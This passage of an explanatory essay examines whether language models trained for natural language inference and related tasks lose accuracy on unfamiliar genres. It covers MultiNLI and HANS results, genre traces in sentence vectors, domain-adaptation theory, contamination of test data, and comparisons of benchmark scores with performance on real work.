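Clues in the hypothesis matter much less for these models. On the hard pairs, the models of 2018 scored 13 to 16 points below their overall accuracy on seen genres, while the best later model scored only 3 points below. The simplest HANS shortcut has also almost disappeared in the best model. The other two remain: if the HANS scores cover both labels and the models still get nearly every entailed pair right, they get only about 40 to 45 per cent of the non-entailed ones. (The paper also lists a best score of 98.9 for HANS as a whole, which does not fit with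 the lower scores on two of its three parts.)

Better training data may help more than larger models. Gupta and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 model on WANLI, a newer, higher-quality NLI dataset. The model's in-domain accuracy was only 78.3 per cent, but its accuracy did not fall sharply on any part of HANS. In this case the model with the lower in-domain score was more robust, although scores on WANLI and MultiNLI are not directly comparable because the test pairs differ.

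Without solved examples in their input, early general-purpose models that had not been fine-tuned for NLI scored close to chance on HANS. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6 per cent without examples and 73.2 per cent with a few. GPT-2 stayed near 50 per cent either way.

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with up to 405 billion parameters. Without examples, the models did poorly on HANS, MultiNLI and SNLI. A single example helped considerably, and most of the improvement came from the first three or four. A few examples can hardly teach a model English word order, so the poor results without examples were probably due in part to the form of the task. With examples, larger models also did clearly better than smaller ones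 on HANS and MultiNLI. Madaan and colleagues found almost no overlap between HANS and the training text they checked, so memorised test items probably don't explain the higher scores. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

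## What sentence representations encode about genre

The RepEval systems' scores could not show whether the systems relied on shortcuts, so their sentence vectors are worth examining. Nangia and colleagues found that the vectors carry a trace of genre. Without that trace, the classifier would get the same kind of input from every genre, which would easily explain equal scores on seen and unseen genres.

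### The nearest-neighbour test

The five teams submitted their systems' vectors for all the premises and hypotheses in the test sets. Nangia and colleagues drew 1,000 sentences at random from the matched test set and, for each one, found the other sentence in that set with the most similar vector. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

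A sentence's nearest neighbour came from the same genre between 54.7 and 74.0 per cent of the time, depending on the system. A randomly chosen neighbour would match about 20 per cent of the time, since the matched set has five genres of equal size. The more accurate systems tended to have higher percentages, but that link depends mainly on the highest and lowest figures. The other three lie between 67.0 and 69.2 per cent, and differences that small could be due to chance with 1,000 sentences.

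A flaw in the test inflates all five figures. A premise and its three hypotheses share a genre by construction, but they also share a subject and many words, so they are often each other's nearest neighbours. For example, all five systems placed one sampled hypothesis, about critics who loved a Merchant-Ivory film, closest to its own premise. In the better systems, such as Nie and Bansal's, the three nearest neighbours of some sentences were the other three sentences in their group.

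A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If a share f of the nearest neighbours are related sentences and the rest match the genre at a rate r, the test gives

f + (1 − f)r.

If the vectors carried no other information about genre, r would be 20 per cent. The lowest result, 54.7, would then require an f of 43 per cent, and the highest, 74.0, an f of 68 per cent. Nangia and colleagues do not report f, so related sentences could account for the whole result. They could also explain why better systems scored higher, since a system that is good at inference may place a premise and its hypotheses closer together. Repeating the test without the related sentences would show whether they explain these results.

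A match between sentence vectors could reflect subject as much as style. One sampled sentence from a travel guide described students who love the culture and history of their school. Four of the five systems placed it closest to a sentence from telephone speech or Slate, usually one about school and loving something. The test also covered only the genres in the training data, so it cannot show whether vectors for sentences from letters or the 9/11 report form separate groups.

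### How a classifier can ignore genre

A trace of genre need not affect accuracy. Suppose that a sentence's vector is the sum of a part z that encodes its meaning and a part g that encodes its genre, and that the two kinds of part are at right angles. The similarity of two sentences, measured here by the dot product, is then

(z + g)·(z′ + g′) = z·z′ + g·g′.

Two sentences from the same genre have the same g, which makes them more similar even if their meanings are unrelated. A nearest-neighbour search therefore picks up the genre. A linear classifier with weights w computes

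w·(z + g) = w·z + w·g,

and if training has made w·g zero, or the same for every genre, its answers do not depend on genre at all.

The design of the RepEval systems makes this easier, because all but TALP-UPC's gave the classifier the difference between the premise vector u and the hypothesis vector v. If a genre shifts both vectors by the same amount g, the difference is unchanged, since (u + g) − (v + g) = u − v. The cancellation is probably incomplete, because the same crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for every genre and their sentences may carry less of the premise's style. The classifiers also received other inputs in which the shift does not cancel.

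### A bound on error in a new genre

Learning theory has a result on how the separation between two domains relates to accuracy. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered tasks with two labels and a set H of models that a training method could produce. Write E(h) for the error rate of model h in the old genre and E′(h) for its error rate in the new one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

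E′(h) ≤ E(h) + ½D + 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) + λ.

E(h) is the error that an in-domain test estimates. D measures how different the two genres are with respect to the models in H. Two models may disagree more often in one genre than in the other, and D is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of models in H. It ranges from 0 to 2, and researchers can estimate it from unlabelled text.

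The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating D from only m texts per genre. It shrinks as m increases and grows with d, the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of texts that models in H can label in every possible way.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single model in H can reach across the two genres. It is large when label shift is strong, because no model can then fit the labeling rules of both genres.

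The proof compares h with the model h* that achieves λ. In the new genre, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½D higher than in the old genre, and in the old genre it is at most E(h) + E(h*). Adding these up gives

E′(h) ≤ E′(h*) + E(h) + E(h*) + ½D = E(h) + ½D + λ,

and the square-root term then covers the error in estimating D.

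Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell the two genres apart. The estimate is 2(1 − s), where s is the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two genres. If the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time in each genre, s is 0.2 and the divergence is 1.6, which would add 80 points to the bound. A model with an in-domain error of 25 per cent would then have a guaranteed error of at most 105 per cent, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. The square-root term can be just as unhelpful, since it is about 1.8 with d = 100, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 texts per genre, and neural networks usually have a far larger d.

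The bound is also only an upper limit on error in the new genre. If D and λ are small, a low error carries over, but a large D does not necessarily raise the error. The equal accuracy of the RepEval systems is therefore not evidence that D is small.

### When matching the genres raises error

The bound suggests training the encoder so that vectors from different genres look alike, which lowers D. But the encoder also affects λ. In the example by Zhao and colleagues described at the start, where inputs are single numbers, shifting the two domains onto the same range lowers the divergence to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1, so no rule works well in both domains.

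Matching can also do harm when a label is more common in one genre than in the other. Suppose that 80 per cent of film reviews are positive but only 20 per cent of customer letters are, and that an encoder gives both genres the same distribution of vectors. Any classifier using these vectors must then label the same share of each genre positive. If it labels every review correctly, it also labels 80 per cent of the letters positive, and at least 60 per cent of the letters are mislabelled. If it labels half of each genre positive, it mislabels at least 30 per cent of each. In every case the two error rates add up to at least 60 per cent, whereas an encoder that kept information about genre in its vectors might allow a classifier to label nearly every text correctly.

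Zhao and colleagues proved a general version for two labels:

E + E′ ≥ ½(J_labels − J_vectors)².

J is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. J_labels compares how common each label is in the two genres, and J_vectors compares how the vectors are distributed. The bound holds when J_labels is at least as large as J_vectors. For the reviews and letters, the bound gives a minimum total error of only about 14 per cent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always the tightest bound.

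They also trained networks to recognise handwritten and printed digits in one image collection while matching the representations to those of a second collection with different label frequencies. In four such experiments, accuracy on the second collection rose quickly within the first ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the original training images kept improving.

This particular drawback should not arise in MultiNLI, where the three labels are about equally common in every genre. It could arise in sentiment analysis or toxic comment detection, where label frequencies vary widely between sources. The problem in the example with single numbers could still affect NLI, because it can arise whenever matching brings together texts with different correct labels.

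### Training against a domain discriminator

One team in MRQA 2019, the reading comprehension competition, tried to remove domain information during training. Lee, Kim and Park (2019), in *Domain-agnostic Question-Answering with Adversarial Training*, added a second network, a discriminator, to a BERT model. The discriminator receives one vector that BERT computes for the question and passage together, and it learns to predict which of the six training datasets they came from. BERT meanwhile learns to answer the questions and to leave the discriminator guessing. Its training loss is

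L = L_answers + 0.01 × KL(uniform ‖ discriminator's prediction),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the discriminator gives all six datasets the same probability. The two networks train in alternation.

Fisch and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues' method raised average F1 on the twelve held-out datasets by 1.9 points for BERT-Base, but by only 0.4 for the stronger BERT-Large. Scores improved on nine of the twelve datasets. In Lee and colleagues' own results for BERT-Base, scores rose by 4.6 points on the film plots of DuoRC and by 3.6 on the school science textbooks, but fell by 0.8 on the scientific abstracts of BioASQ.

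The result for BERT-Large is poor evidence that the method helps with new text in particular. The submitted system also scored 0.5 points higher than the organisers' BERT-Large baseline on the six training datasets, so the gap between its scores on those datasets and on new text did not shrink. A gain of 0.4 points could also be chance, since McCoy and colleagues' 100 versions of BERT, trained in the same way, differed by up to 1.2 points on MultiNLI.

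Lee and colleagues did not test whether the training had removed the domain information. A discriminator can fail because the information is gone or because that particular network can no longer detect it. Training a new discriminator on the final vectors would help distinguish these cases. Dataset is also not the same as genre. The six datasets differ in their questions too, and the organisers added markers for document titles and paragraph breaks, which could help identify a dataset regardless of its prose.

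*QAGAN* (2022) plotted the vectors of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Ordinary training on question answering made the clusters for the different datasets more distinct, and adversarial training reduced the clustering. The plots are some evidence that training on a task can make a model's vectors reflect more strongly which dataset a text came from, even when the model isn't trained to identify the dataset. But a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that a classifier would find in the full vectors.

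### Domain clusters in pretrained models

Models also separate kinds of text before any training on a task. In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: film and television subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. They averaged each model's word vectors into one vector per sentence and clustered these vectors without using the source labels. They then labeled each cluster with its most common source and measured purity, the share of sentences whose cluster label matched their actual source.

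| Model | Purity, 5 clusters | Purity, 15 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| LDA, a topic model based on word counts | 24.3 | 30.8 |
| word2vec, one fixed vector per word | 53.7 | 73.4 |
| XLNet | 55.7 | 72.7 |
| GPT-2 | 70.3 | 82.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.6 | 89.9 |
| BERT-base | 87.7 | 88.4 |

(For random clusters, the published figure with five clusters is 15.1 per cent, which must be a mistake, since purity cannot fall below 20 per cent with five equal sources.)

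BERT and RoBERTa did best, perhaps because they use the words on both sides when they compute a word's vector, while GPT-2 uses only the words before it. Vocabulary alone accounts for much of the separation, as the word2vec row shows. The five sources differ greatly in subject, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the separation is due to style.

The misplaced sentences suggest that topic and style both affect how BERT groups text. It put a subtitle about a "high priest of the boars" with the Koran, and a line about viruses from a legal text with the medical documents. Of the 372 sentences from other sources that it put with the subtitles, 61 per cent contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40 per cent of all sentences. Misplaced sentences were also short, averaging 11.6 tokens against 20.5 overall. Aharoni and Goldberg argue that such placements are often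 sensible and that a text's source is too crude a definition of its domain.

They also trained translation systems on the same five sources and measured BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. The system trained on medical text scored 56.5 on medical text but 18.3 on legal text, where the system trained on legal text scored 59.0. Sources that form separate clusters transferred badly here, but RepEval systems with clustered vectors transferred well, so clustering alone is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose.

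Work on more recent models has mostly looked at subject matter. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) recorded the hidden states (the vectors that each layer computes) of four language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters while the models processed questions on mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities. The spread of the values in each layer differed by subject, including for questions from datasets with other formats, and fine-tuning two of the models left these differences largely unchanged. The encoder DeBERTa showed no clear pattern, but this does not contradict the results for BERT, because the spread of the values is a much cruder summary than the vector itself.

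Hipolito Garcia and colleagues then used the hidden states to decide which of several models should answer a question. They report accuracy 12.3 per cent higher than with models fine-tuned for the subject. Information about domain in the hidden states can therefore be useful, and removing it would also remove this benefit.

*Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) adds a comparison of texts in the same format. It plotted questions from 14 high-school subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and the subjects formed separate clusters in an early, a middle and a late layer of a language model. The plots used t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but can distort the distances between groups, so they show that the subjects are separate but not how far apart they are.

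### What a successful probe can show

A more precise method is to train a probe to predict genre from a model's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain information from which genre can be inferred. But *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical categories may just recognise individual words and infer the category from them. A genre probe would be especially prone to this, because a word like "uh" is enough to identify much telephone speech. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) repeats another warning from the probing literature, that high probe accuracy does not establish that the model uses the information when it produces output.

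A probe that predicts something other than genre can test more directly whether hidden states stay useful when the writing style changes. Mishra and colleagues' medical probe predicts whether an answer is correct, and its AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.13, depending on the language model, when the style changed. A much simpler probe, using only the difference between the average hidden states for correct and wrong answers, did about as well, and a small neural network was no real improvement. A single direction in the hidden states therefore stays largely useful across writing styles, whether or not the hidden states also reveal the style.

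### Erasing the source

Researchers can also remove information about a text's source from finished vectors and see what changes. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Medium Is Not the Message* for embeddings, which are vectors designed so that texts with similar meanings are close together. They used LEACE, which changes the vectors as little as possible while removing all linear correlation with a chosen label, here the source. Afterwards, no linear classifier can predict the source better than one that always gives the same answer, at least on the data used to fit LEACE.

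Newspaper articles and summaries of US congressional bills tended to form separate clusters even when they covered the same policy topic. Erasing information about the source from the embeddings raised the purity of the topic clusters for all ten models, including from 35 to 51 per cent for MiniLM, a small embedding model. For Supreme Court cases, another model, E5-base, ranked the matching summary from another website first 37 per cent of the time before the erasure and 74 per cent afterwards. Scores on unrelated retrieval and similarity benchmarks did not fall.

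These gains fit the calculation with z and g. Clustering and retrieval compare whole vectors, so a trace of the source distorts every comparison. A trained classifier can learn to ignore that trace, so erasing it might barely improve the classifier's accuracy. Fan and colleagues suspect that the way developers train embedding models contributes to the separation. Each batch of examples often comes from a single source, so the model learns to distinguish texts within a source, but training does little to bring texts from different sources together.

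In a follow-up, *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the trace was left. On summaries of Supreme Court cases from three websites, a linear probe identified the source with an AUROC of 0.999 before the erasure and 0.615 after it. A small neural network, which can use non-linear patterns, still reached 0.88 after the erasure. Even so, the erasure made the vectors much more useful for searching across sources, raising the share of searches with the matching summary among the first ten results from 63 to 80 per cent.

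Removing more of the source trace did not always improve topic clustering. On a collection of bills, executive orders and news articles, Kiepura and colleagues also tested methods that work without source labels. One method lowered the linear probe's AUROC to 0.71 and produced topic clusters with a purity of 26 per cent. Another left the AUROC at 0.88, but its clusters had a purity of 32 per cent.

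Their experiments cover only language and source, and they leave open whether the results extend to genre or writing style. The source labels partly stand in for genre, since a tweet and a bill differ in genre as well as source. Testing the RepEval inference itself would require erasing genre information from an NLI system's vectors, retraining its classifier, and comparing accuracy on seen and unseen genres before and after.

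## Scores of pretrained and general-purpose models

The networks that competed in RepEval 2017 are obsolete, so their equal scores on seen and unseen genres matter today only if stronger models also score equally on both. In the two 2017 papers on MultiNLI, Williams and colleagues expected problems with unfamiliar genres "to become more conspicuous" once models could fit the training genres better, while Nangia and colleagues wrote only that a disparity might appear as systems improved.

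A stronger model can learn patterns peculiar to travel guides, which help with other travel guides but not with letters. Its accuracy should therefore rise faster on seen genres than on unseen ones. Results from 2017 show faint signs of this. Nangia and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues' method of weighting words improved accuracy only on the seen genres. When Williams and colleagues added SNLI's captions to the training data, the gap between seen and unseen genres widened by 0.3 or 0.4 points for all three of their models. But no gap exceeded 0.6 points, and differences this small could easily be chance.

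### The gap in stronger models

Testing the forecast requires scores on seen and unseen genres from models of very different strength. The first three rows of the table cover all the test pairs. The last three cover only the hard pairs, which a classifier could not label correctly from the hypothesis alone. The final row gives the best scores of the pretrained networks in Gupta and colleagues' 2023 study.

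| Model | Pairs | Seen genres | Unseen genres | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM baseline, 2017 | All | 66.9 | 66.9 | 0.0 |
| ESIM, 2017 | All | 72.3 | 72.1 | 0.2 |
| Chen and colleagues' attention model, 2017 | All | 76.8 | 75.8 | 1.0 |
| ESIM, 2018 | Hard | 59.3 | 58.9 | 0.4 |
| DIIN, 2018 | Hard | 64.1 | 64.4 | −0.3 |
| Best pretrained models, 2023 | Hard | 88.4 | 88.2 | 0.2 |

The gap rises with accuracy in the first three rows, as forecast, though even the largest gap is within its margin of error of about 1.2 points. The last three rows don't fit the forecast, because the gap stayed close to zero while accuracy on the hard pairs rose by 24 points between DIIN and the best pretrained models.

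With about 4,500 hard pairs on each side, the last gap has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so a gap of 1 point could have gone unnoticed, but not one of 3 points. The two best scores may also belong to different models. The hard pairs are only about half of the test, so a gap could have opened on the easy half. That seems unlikely, because on the easy pairs, clues from the crowdworkers' writing point to the right answer in every genre.

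Stacey and colleagues' results suggest that the two groups of genres are about equally hard for pretrained models, so a difference in difficulty is probably not hiding a drop in scores either. Pretrained models still do somewhat worse on unfamiliar text, as in Calderon and colleagues' single-genre experiment, where DeBERTa lost an average of 1.5 points.

On this evidence, the gap did not grow noticeably as models improved. One possible reason is that the models fit their training data more closely, as the forecast assumed, but learned the crowdworkers' habits more than the features of the training genres. Those habits carry over to the unseen genres.

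Pretraining is another likely reason. In their conclusion, Nangia and colleagues also predicted that large outside datasets would be crucial to further progress, because many MultiNLI pairs require background knowledge. They were right, and this made their other prediction harder to test. A model that learns most of its English from outside text depends less on the travel guides and Slate articles in MultiNLI's training data.

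### What "unseen" means after pretraining

Letters asking for donations were a new kind of text for the LSTM trained from scratch in 2017, except for what its pretrained word vectors had captured. The pretraining data of a model trained on a large web crawl probably includes thousands of such letters. It may even include the ones in the test, because MultiNLI's premises come from freely available sources, such as government websites and the 9/11 Commission's public report. For such a model, an "unseen" genre is only one with no labelled pairs in the fine-tuning data.

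A small gap for a pretrained model therefore supports a narrower conclusion than a small gap did in 2017. It suggests that a model can learn the task from labelled pairs in some genres and apply it to other genres it was pretrained on. This is relevant to many users, since ordinary letters and phone calls are common in web text or resemble text that is. It is less informative for a hospital whose notes have never been online.

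If a general-purpose model answers from a prompt and was never trained on MultiNLI, it has had no labelled pairs from any of the ten genres, so the matched test is no more in-domain than the mismatched one. Any difference between the two scores comes from difficulty, chance or the text used in pretraining. If the developers included MultiNLI in a later stage of training, the matched test is in-domain again, but outsiders often cannot tell whether they did.

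### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. It violates the first condition for a sound test score, which is that the test items played no part in building the model.

A short calculation shows what it does to a gap. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the pairs from seen genres and c′ of those from unseen genres. If its accuracy on the remaining pairs is a for seen genres and a′ for unseen ones, its measured scores are

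A = c + (1 − c)a and A′ = c′ + (1 − c′)a′.

If a model has memorised the same share c of both tests, the measured gap between its scores is (1 − c)(a − a′), where a and a′ are its real accuracies. This is always smaller than the real gap. For example, a model with real accuracies of 85 and 80 per cent that has memorised 60 per cent of each test would score 94 and 92, so its gap would shrink from 5 points to 2.

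The accuracy gap between seen and unseen genres can disappear if a model has memorised a larger share of the pairs from unseen genres. Suppose that without memorisation it would score 90 per cent on seen genres and 85 per cent on unseen ones. If it has memorised a third of the pairs from unseen genres and none from seen ones, it scores 90 per cent on both.

Memorised test answers can also distort the ranking of models. A model with a real accuracy of 80 per cent that has memorised half of the test scores 90, and so beats a model that scores 88 without memorising any of it. On a new genre, where memorised answers are useless, the second model would probably do far better.

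Scores on MultiNLI's development sets deserve more suspicion than scores on its test sets, because a model's training data is more likely to include the development labels. Williams and colleagues released the development pairs with the official label and all five individual labels, so a crawler could collect the pairs and labels together. They released the test pairs without labels, and a website scores the answers. Training data could still include the test sentences, but the labels would have to come from another source.

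Pretraining on a text may help a model with examples drawn from it, even without their labels. Wu and colleagues' models did better on passages closer to their training text. Similarly, a model pretrained on the 9/11 report may do better on premises from that report than on premises from a report that wasn't in its training data.

Detecting contamination is difficult even when the training data are public. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods on OPT and OLMo2. One measures the probability the model assigns to the least likely words in a test item, and the other tests whether the model can complete an item from its opening. The results were mostly inconclusive, although they suggested that the models had not memorised the test sets outright. Searching OLMo2's public training data was harder than the researchers had expected, because most search methods need an enormous index.

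Consistently low scores make heavy contamination unlikely, because a model that has memorised a test should do well on it. Such scores can be more reassuring than any detection method. High scores are harder to interpret, since they could come from a model that performs well on every genre or from one that was trained on the answers.

### Current models on different kinds of text

Some recent experiments test general-purpose models on the same task in several genres without training them for it. *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (Li, Chen and He, 2026) tested seven models on pronouns that Chinese speakers leave out. For example, someone asked "Did you see Bill today?" can answer with the Chinese for "saw him", and the listener has to supply "I". Models must do the same to work out who did what.

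The texts came from OntoNotes, a collection whose annotations mark the missing pronouns and what they refer to. Li and colleagues sampled 172 documents from six genres: broadcast news, newswire, magazines, web blogs, broadcast conversation and telephone conversation. The documents contained 3,607 missing pronouns.

In one version of the task, the model chose from a list of words or phrases that the missing pronoun might refer to. In another, it had to name the person or thing without a list. The table gives percentage accuracy over all six genres.

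| Model | Choosing from a list | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.5 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.4 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.8 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 21.0 | 31.6 |
| o4-mini | 19.4 | 29.1 |

Every model did worse when given a list of options, although a list might be expected to make the task easier. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to very low accuracy on the two conversational genres. In conversation, people often refer to the same person through a long series of pronouns and omissions, and rarely use a name. The models tended to pick a name or a full noun phrase from the list even when it referred to someone else.

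The same problem did not arise with open questions, so the loss on conversation came from combining that genre with a list of choices. A researcher who had used only the list would have overestimated how badly the models understood conversation. The form of the question also changed the ranking. DeepSeek-R1, the best model on open questions, is in the middle of the group when choosing from a list. The correlation between the two columns is only about 0.1. Seven models are too few to estimate it precisely, but there is no sign of a stable order.

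The models may have done badly on conversation because it was unfamiliar or because it leaves more for the reader to work out. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because Li and colleagues did not measure human accuracy by genre. They did show that much of the difficulty lies in detecting missing pronouns. When DeepSeek-R1 translated 120 passages into English, it rendered 36 per cent of the missing pronouns correctly, compared with 79 per cent once the researchers marked where they were missing. A genre in which speakers omit more pronouns would therefore lower the model's accuracy even if every word were familiar.

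Contamination is unlikely to have raised these scores much. Li and colleagues point out that OntoNotes stores its texts and annotations in separate files, and that the models did poorly throughout. The first argument is weaker, since a crawler could collect both files, and training on the texts alone may help a model. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study left out the most expensive models of its time, so stronger models may do much better.

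In a second study, similar scores across genres may only reflect guessing. *ALHD* (2025) tested whether models can tell AI-written Arabic from human writing. It split the data in several ways, some of which changed the source or genre between training and testing. Prompted models scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every split. If half the texts were AI-written, guessing would give about the same score on any genre.

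Trained models did much better overall, with a mean accuracy of 0.91 for versions of BERT and 0.82 for older methods when they used the full dataset. But performance varied considerably between the splits. *ALHD* warns against using such models on genres they have not seen, but the sources also differed in length, from short tweets to very long texts, and some were in dialect while others were in Modern Standard Arabic.

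*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared model output with human writing in English and Czech and found that models imitated some text types better than others. The most popular model was often not the best choice for a particular genre. For one older model, GPT-3.5 turbo, changing the instructions that precede the user's request altered its style more than switching to a newer OpenAI model did. Writing in a genre is a different skill from understanding it, so these results are weak evidence about accuracy on language understanding tasks. They do illustrate that a prompted model has no single score, because its behaviour depends on the prompt.

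Models trained on the task can also lose accuracy on new genres, as the pretrained networks in DISRPT 2025 did when labeling discourse relations. Genre still matters after pretraining on a great deal of text, even though pretrained models show almost no gap between familiar and new genres on MultiNLI.

### Rewording and repeated tries

Rewording a question is a milder change than switching to a new genre. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) rewords questions from benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and other skills. An AI model rewrites each question with a different structure or style, and other models check that the meaning has stayed the same. Every question in the study has at least 5 valid wordings, and typically 7 to 10.

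The method then sorts questions by how a model does on them. A question is reliable if the model answers every wording correctly, brittle if it answers only some correctly, and absent if it answers none correctly. If R is the share of reliable questions and B the share of brittle ones, the model's accuracy A with any one choice of wordings must satisfy

R ≤ A ≤ R + B.

Two hypothetical models could both score 80 per cent on the original wording but differ in how much their scores depend on it. For the first, 78 per cent of the questions are reliable and 4 per cent brittle, so its score could only vary between 78 and 82 per cent with other wordings from the set. For the second, 60 per cent are reliable and 35 per cent brittle, so its score could be anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent. A user applying a model to differently written text should prefer the first, but couldn't tell the two apart by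 their benchmark scores.

These limits apply only to the wordings tested. A new genre also brings new subjects and longer or messier passages, which rewording a question does not reproduce.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The paper compares accuracy on a single try with consistent accuracy, which requires a model to succeed across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

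The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try. Their consistent accuracy averaged 85.8 per cent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4, so models within 2 points of each other on a single try were up to 12 points apart on this stricter measure. With only 136 families, a difference between two models has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so the order within the top five is uncertain.

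Part of the fall comes from requiring several right answers in a row instead of one. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with mistakes occurring at random, gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89 per cent of the time. A high single-try score is therefore compatible with a much lower consistent score, though the fall still matters to someone who needs every answer to be right.

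Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed on it at least once in four tries, so the prompts are not a sample of ordinary use either. They wrote the prompts themselves, which reduces the risk of contamination. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so the overall figures are less informative about text than they seem.

*Humanity's First Exam* varies the details of a task but never changes the source of the text while keeping the task fixed, so it offers only indirect evidence about new genres. If a model's answers change between near-copies of an easy question, a single in-domain score is an unreliable basis for predicting its answers on less similar text.

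### From benchmarks to real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on its staff's work. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these and four other models tasks that Epoch's staff do. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

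A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the top models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent on this kind of work. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, Anthropic's next model gained 17 points and OpenAI's gained none, although both new models reached the top of the index.

The October round had only 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round had as many, and the difference between the two models varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points (a guess), the 17-point difference would have a margin of error of about 17 points. It is reasonable evidence that the models differ on this work, but poor evidence of how much.

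Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch's own tasks also require a model to gather context and use tools, which a question with a fixed answer does not.

A single index can also hide differences between the benchmarks it combines. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of two earlier models. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). The models were close enough for their order to change with the subject tested, so a user who chose by the overall index would have picked the one with the lower software engineering score.

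Like *Humanity's First Exam*, Epoch's comparison does not isolate genre. The tasks, tools, length of the work and grading all differ from those in the benchmarks, and any of these differences could have produced the 17 points. To measure the effect of genre, Epoch would have to set the same task with different kinds of source material, for instance by asking for the same summary from a research paper, a set of emails and a meeting transcript.
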